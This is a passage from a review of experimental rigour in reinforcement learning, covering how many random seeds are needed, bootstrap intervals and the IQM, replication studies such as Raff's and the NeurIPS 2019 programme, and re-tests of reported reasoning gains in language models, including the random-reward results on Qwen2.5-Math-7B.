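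Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, observed rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every task they tried. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away from the landing site until the time limit ended the episode. In Cliff World, where the agent must walk along the edge of a cliff, a few learned to jump off immediately. They argue that dropping these runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They consider the interquartile mean (IQM) most useful for combining results from many different games, since some Atari games are almost trivial and others almost impossible, and both can distort an average.

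The IQM does not fully separate these two uses, because it removes the lowest scores whether they come from an impossible game or from a failed run on an easy one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting other measures, including the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human performance. For the eight scores in the example, the gap to a target of 1 is 0.425. If the lowest score fell from 0.1 to −5.0, the gap would rise to about 1.06. They also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, so that readers can see both failures and successes.

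Rare failures are also hard to detect with few runs. On the PuddleWorld task, about 5% of DQN's runs had very low returns. Ten runs will include none of these about 60% of the time, which makes the average too high and the interval too narrow. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs gave an accurate bootstrap interval in this case, and about 30 gave an accurate average. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few.

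### Thirty-seven million short runs

Jordan and colleagues tested how reliable intervals are on a much larger scale. They used eight algorithms, including PPO, and fourteen small tasks, such as balancing a pole and finding the way through a grid. They ran each of the 112 combinations about 334,000 times, about 37 million runs in total, and treated the averages as the true values. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments for each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per combination, and calculated bootstrap intervals for each one.

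A method for calculating 95% intervals should get every algorithm's interval right in at least 95% of the experiments. Whether it did depended on how the researchers combined the tasks. One scheme weighted every task equally. In others, a procedure set some of the weights so that no algorithm could rank first merely because the weights favored it.

- With one of these adversarial schemes, the intervals were reliable with as few as ten seeds, but only because they were so wide that they could not separate the algorithms.
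- With equal weights, they became reliable with 50 or 100 seeds. The paper gives both numbers.
- With adversarial weights for the tasks alone, they needed 100.

Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per task. Even with 100 seeds and equal weights, the intervals averaged 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds unless it was clearly ahead of the rest. Adding tasks reduced the uncertainty, while adding similarly good algorithms increased it.

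Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs are enough, but they used a different standard from the one behind these numbers. They checked one interval at a time, whereas Jordan and colleagues required all eight to be correct together. Jordan and colleagues also used the mean, because they wanted to count an algorithm's worst failures, and rare failures make a mean harder to estimate than an IQM.

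They also used a strict test of which algorithm was best, counting an algorithm as a possible winner if its interval overlapped the leader's. Two averages can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little, and requiring no overlap takes about twice as many runs as testing the difference directly. A direct test would therefore cut the "hundreds or thousands" of runs by about half, which is still far more than five.

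### Better statistics or different experiments

Agarwal and colleagues think researchers will have to manage with few runs. Google's *RLiable* (2021), their announcement of a free program for calculating the IQM and its intervals, calls extra runs impractical on demanding benchmarks such as Atari at the full 200 million frames. They expect future benchmarks to be even more demanding, so faster computers will not solve the problem. They recommend reporting the uncertainty and using measures that need fewer runs.

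Jordan and colleagues reply that this is often not enough. If an experiment cannot distinguish the algorithms, a better interval will show that, but the researcher will still not know which is best. They estimate that making typical published comparisons reliable would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing. They would keep benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a small experiment, but they want researchers to rely more on experiments that explain why a method works.

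In one such experiment, Jordan and colleagues used the four-room building in which they also tested exploration bonuses. One goal was 10 steps from the start and earned 5 points, and another was 17 steps away and earned 10. Some agents received the bonus, while others began new episodes in places they had seldom visited. The researchers measured how well the agents had learned to act from every position in the building. Restarting in seldom-visited places improved behaviour across more of the building, but even these agents remained far from optimal.

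Such experiments still need statistics. Jordan and colleagues ran each version 100 times, which was feasible only because the building was tiny. For large tasks, they suggest studying questions that need only one training run. A researcher could pause an agent, try a different exploration method for a short time, measure what changed, then return the agent to its earlier state and repeat. This would show how the method affects that agent during training, but not how often training succeeds with new seeds.

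Explanations from small tasks may also fail on larger ones. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, try to address this problem with artificial tasks of adjustable size. A random neural network defines the best action in every state, and the reward depends on how close the agent's action comes to it. Researchers can therefore change one property, such as the number of actions or how often the agent receives a reward, and measure exactly how far PPO or SAC falls short of the best policy. In these tasks, however, the best immediate action is also the best in the long run. They therefore leave out an important difficulty of most real problems, where an agent must sometimes accept a lower reward now to get a higher one later.

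A researcher can combine the two approaches by reporting an IQM with its interval and explaining why the algorithm works. The practical disagreement is about what to conclude from five runs on each of 26 games. Agarwal and colleagues would accept a cautious claim about the suite as a whole if the interval supports it. Jordan and colleagues would treat the scores as examples of what can happen rather than as proof of a ranking.

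### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers use the statistics that Agarwal and colleagues recommended. Blüml and colleagues used the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals for their altered Atari games. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports bootstrap intervals for the IQM and tests the difference between algorithms directly. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, calls the IQM with these intervals the "community accepted way" to get significant results, but its experiments used only five seeds.

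Conferences have encouraged better reporting but do not require enough runs. The checklist reproduced in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes instructions to state what error bars measure and how they were calculated, but no minimum number of seeds. *RL-IF* (2026) answers "Yes" to the question about statistical significance, citing its use of at least three seeds and standard errors. If returns follow a normal distribution, the range within one standard error of a three-run average contains the true value only about 58% of the time. A 95% interval would be more than four times as wide.

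The experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) originally used three seeds. The researchers later increased this to nine, though they shortened most of the extra runs to save computing time. The new method still had the highest central estimates from the second round of feedback onwards, but some of its advantages were not statistically significant.

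*CRAX* (2026), a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from different numbers of seeds on eight tasks. With three seeds, the intervals overlapped so much that the ranking of the algorithms was unclear. On average, the intervals extended above and below the mean by about 90% of its value with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The developers used ten seeds for the main results, which still left a margin of about 30% on the hardest tasks.

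Larger samples are easier to collect on small tasks. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds for every version of its algorithm and compares the versions seed by seed.

Comparisons between language models trained with reinforcement learning also need many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, puts the standard deviation between runs at about five percentage points. Confirming a gain of two points, which is typical of many published results, would take about 99 seeds per version, and the guide notes that almost nobody runs that many. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that improvements in AI agents are often based on one run or a handful. It also withdraws an earlier conclusion, based on a single result of 0 successes in 14 attempts, because five seeds gave success rates from 0% to 86%.

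These examples suggest that statistical methods have improved more than the number of runs has grown. But there are too few examples to show what a typical paper does. That would require counting the seeds used in every paper at a conference, over several years.

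## Re-running published claims, including those about language models

Even when researchers use enough seeds, outsiders who repeat the work can catch problems the researchers missed, as the people who retuned Rainbow did. Some outsiders have checked whole collections of papers this way.

### Reimplementing 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to write working programs for 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. Raff calls this independent reproducibility, but it was replication because the code was new. An attempt succeeded if the new program confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. Claims about speed only had to be right within an order of magnitude, so a program that ran 300 times faster could confirm a claim of 700 times. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

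Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper. Ten of them were related to success at the usual 5% threshold, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Some of the clearer patterns were:

- Papers that stated their hyperparameters, or how the authors had chosen them, were easier to replicate.
- Mainly theoretical papers were harder to replicate than those with a more practical focus.
- Raff never succeeded with a paper that needed a computer cluster.
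- Readable papers did best, and those that Raff had to read only once always succeeded. This is partly circular, because a simple method also takes fewer readings to implement.

The year of publication made no clear difference, so the study gives no sign that the problem was getting worse. Whether the authors had released their code made no clear difference either.

For 50 papers, Raff wrote to the authors. Raff replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may have supplied missing details, but authors who trust their results may also be more willing to answer questions about them. Raff's success rate was 46% for these 50 papers and 68% for the other 205, which suggests that Raff mostly wrote to authors when a paper was hard to replicate.

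The 63.5% figure is not a good estimate for machine learning as a whole. Raff made all the attempts alone, many of them for a software library that needed well-known algorithms that other people had already implemented. A failed attempt also doesn't show that the result was false. One success took four and a half years of occasional work, and Raff rarely suspected that published results were wrong. More often, the paper seemed to leave out a step or a setting.

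### The NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme

In 2019 the NeurIPS conference tried to get authors to supply such details. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe the three parts of its programme:

- A code policy stated that the organisers expected code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm, but did not require it.
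- A compulsory checklist asked authors whether they had reported things like hyperparameter ranges and error bars.
- A challenge invited volunteers, many of them students on university courses, to repeat the experiments in accepted papers. They signed up for 173 papers, and the organisers reviewed 84 of their reports.

The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The checklist answers were less encouraging, with error bars marked as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although only 9% were mainly theoretical. About a third of reviewers found the answers useful.

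This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the programme made results more reliable. There was no comparison group, and code sharing was becoming more common anyway. At ICML, another large conference with its own policy, 67% of accepted papers had code in 2019. NeurIPS also received almost 40% more submissions than the year before, so the two sets of papers may have differed in other ways. Researchers with accepted papers had already tried an earlier version of the checklist in 2018, so that year is not a clean baseline for measuring the checklist's effect.

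The organisers counted how many papers had code, not how many had results that held up, and Raff had found no clear link between having code and results holding up. Papers with code got better review scores, but this may be because careful researchers are more likely both to share code and to write good papers. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence of an effect on quality.

A conference could test this by giving the checklist to a random half of its authors and having outsiders try to replicate a sample of papers from each half. NeurIPS already ran a randomised experiment in 2014, when it sent 10% of submissions to two separate groups of reviewers to see how often they agreed.

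### Thirty exam problems

Many recent claims concern language models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model is the policy, and each token (a word or part of a word) it writes is an action. A program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm, the model writes several answers to each problem. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. GRPO uses these advantages to update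 the model much as PPO does, usually with the same kind of clipping.

Researchers often test these models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2024 test has only 30 problems, so each is worth about 3.3 percentage points. Each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 is worth 0.2 points.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each. They changed only the seed, which here determines the words a trained model picks when it writes an answer. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on AMC 2023, a test with 40 problems. This is variation between repeated tests of one trained model, not between training runs.

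One of the models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 in a later set of ten tests. The standard deviation was 4.8 points, or about one and a half problems. If two people each test this model once, their scores will differ by 10 points or more about one time in five. Someone who tests a model once before and once after extra training could therefore report a large gain even if the training had no effect.

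Other details of the test also changed the scores.

| What changed | Effect on the score of the same model |
|---|---|
| Temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks words | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely words | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Testing software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |

Omitting the chat template, the standard markers that show where a user's message begins and ends, also lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions. A low limit on answer length reduced scores too, because it cut the model off before it had finished.

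### How many gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models on the same hardware with the same software. They used ten seeds for the AIME and AMC tests and three for the larger tests. The table shows average scores for R1-Distill-1.5B and seven models that other developers made by training it further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
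|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

Only DeepScaleR was clearly better than the starting point across the tests. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but these practically disappeared. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved more on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to older tests. The two L1 models did not improve, but their developers had mainly wanted shorter answers.

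Whether a gain is statistically significant depends on which sources of randomness the researcher counts. STILL-3 led by 6 points on AIME 2024. That lead is about 2.6 times its standard error if we count only the variation in the models' answers across ten tests. This would normally be significant, but the calculation ignores the choice of exam problems and the training seed, and the lead was only 1.7 points on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement for STILL-3.

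Reinforcement learning helped more when developers started from a model without instruction training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the Oat-Zero method raised the MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%, but the AIME 2025 score only from 8.7% to 8.8%. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored higher on MATH-500, at 82.9%. One model trained with reinforcement learning, Open Reasoner Zero, did beat the instruction-trained version of its starting model on five of six tests.

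Models trained to imitate worked solutions from larger models improved more consistently. OpenThinker, for example, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from. All these models were small, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, and dated from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in much larger models.

### Understated baselines

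A gain is the difference between two scores, so a starting score that is too low because of bad testing inflates the gain as much as a lucky final score. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of the papers gave the starting model a score well below the one in its developers' report or in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored lower than the starting model had when others tested the starting model properly. Possible causes of the low scores included the wrong prompt format, a poor choice of temperature, and software that failed to find the answer in the model's text.

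Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not run the trained models. Better testing might have raised the trained models' scores too, in which case some of the gain would remain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The official chat template considerably lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the score back to its original level without the template, so training had largely taught the model to handle the format.

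Such mistakes can also hide gains. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) first compared its trained model with the wrong earlier version. Correcting this cut the model's gain on AIME 2025 from 40.0 points to 1.5, but turned a loss of 0.8 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, into a gain of 9.5. The error had gone unnoticed in the scores because nearly all the baseline scores had matched. A check of which file the training program had loaded revealed it.

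Disclosure makes such problems easier to find. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that its starting score for the model Qwen3 is lower than the official one. The paper comes with the individual scores of 37 training runs and a script for repeating the test.

### Training with random rewards

One of the seven papers Chandak and colleagues examined had an especially surprising result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with rewards that had less and less to do with mathematics.

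| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

For the Qwen model, random rewards did almost as well as correct ones. But Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards. The effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data. On that test, the incorrect and uninformative rewards changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

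A baseline score that was too low probably explains part of the effect. The untrained model scored 49.4% in these experiments but 64.3% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards would be 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and the gain from correct rewards 14.2 instead of 29.1. This comparison is rough because the two groups tested the models differently. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team raised this model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, just by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt.

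### Why random rewards might help

A review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), describes three competing explanations and considers the question open.

Shao and colleagues favour clipping as the explanation. A random reward is as likely to push a token's probability up as down, but clipping can keep these pushes from cancelling out. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.1 is pushed no higher once it reaches 0.12. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops the increase. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

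Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. After training, it did so in over 90%. Before training, its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without code 28.0%. If these rates stayed the same, using code in 95% of answers would raise the overall score by about 10 points, or just under half of the gain. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and some runs improved while others got worse, depending on the seed.

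Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, did not.

Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen had seen the test problems before. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. It completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems word for word, but none from AIME 2025. This fits the effect of random rewards, which raised scores by 10.2 points on AIME 2024 but little on AIME 2025.

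They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved its score, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers lowered it. This is good evidence that memory matters, but long sums require different skills from competition problems, so random rewards might still help on new competition problems.

The remaining explanation is that random rewards help any model that is already good at the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), incorrect and uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of task. Llama almost never wrote code on these tasks, so a shift towards code cannot explain every case. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen et al. also conclude that such rewards can help without contamination. They found that clipping makes a model more confident in its usual answers, but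 that this confidence alone does not improve its score. They argue that their training problems were new to Qwen because the datasets are not in its published list of sources, but this does not show whether Qwen had seen the test problems.

These explanations can be partly true at the same time. For example, clipping could make a model more likely to output a solution it has memorised.

### A popular model can mislead like a popular benchmark

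Shao and colleagues say that Qwen had become the default model for open research on this kind of training, and cite ten papers whose experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tried two recent methods on other models. One rewards the model for giving its own most common answer to a test question, and the other trains it on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen, but with few exceptions they did not improve the other models.

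If almost any reward raises a model's score, experiments on that model cannot distinguish good ideas from useless ones. Researchers who use only Qwen may pursue methods that researchers using Llama would have dropped. The choice of model can therefore influence research just as the choice of benchmark does. The two effects can also combine, since the random rewards worked best on older tests that Qwen had probably seen.

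The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families of models and including a random or otherwise uninformative reward as a control. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, but training it with random rewards raised it by 21.4, so a new method that gains 20 points on this model may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

It is harder to say how much Qwen's popularity has changed the direction of research. Measuring that would require counting how many published methods fail on other models and finding out whether researchers kept developing those methods anyway.

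### Gains that exceed the variation between seeds

Some recent gains are much too large to be due to the seed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports nine training runs of a model that looks up answers, with three seeds for each of three rewards. The untrained model got 9.2% of the answers exactly right. After up to 180 training steps, the nine models got between 24.9% and 32.2%. The smallest gain was 15.7 points, while runs with the same reward differed by at most 5.2 points.

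The same runs used enough seeds to show that training worked, but too few to show which of two similar rewards was better. Rewarding partly correct answers gave an average of 30.5%, and adding a bonus for using the right format gave 30.7%. When the researchers also counted later results from the longer runs, the order reversed, with 31.8% without the bonus and 31.5% with it.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, trained two models to use diagnostic tools in machine-learning projects. The smaller model's success rate rose from 24.8% to 52.4%, and the larger model's rose from 35.6% to 69.2%. Imitating demonstrations produced the first part of each gain, and reinforcement learning added the last 14.0 points for the smaller model and 24.8 for the larger. Yu and colleagues tested each model ten times per task but trained it only once, so they did not measure how much the result depends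 on the training seed. If the standard deviation between training runs were 5 points, as in *What Broke & Why*, the larger model's gain from reinforcement learning would still be about five standard deviations.

Training runs can also vary much less than that. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six mathematics tests, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Averaging over several tests, with 16 answers to each problem, removes much of the noise in individual test scores. With so little variation, four or five runs per version would be enough to detect a gain of one point.

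*DyJR* (2026) reports smaller gains with suitable caution. Its method averaged 1.5 and 2.3 points more than two rival methods over three runs each, and the paper does not claim that these differences are statistically significant.

Repeating the training can also show which part of a claim is reliable. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method, Cue-GRPO, with ordinary GRPO on AIME problems. It measures how often a model solves a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeds.

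| Training seed | Lead over GRPO with one attempt, in points | Lead over GRPO with 256 attempts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The main experiment used seed 42, which happened to give the largest lead on both measures. That seed alone would have suggested that the new method also helps with a single attempt. The other two seeds support only the gain with 256 attempts.
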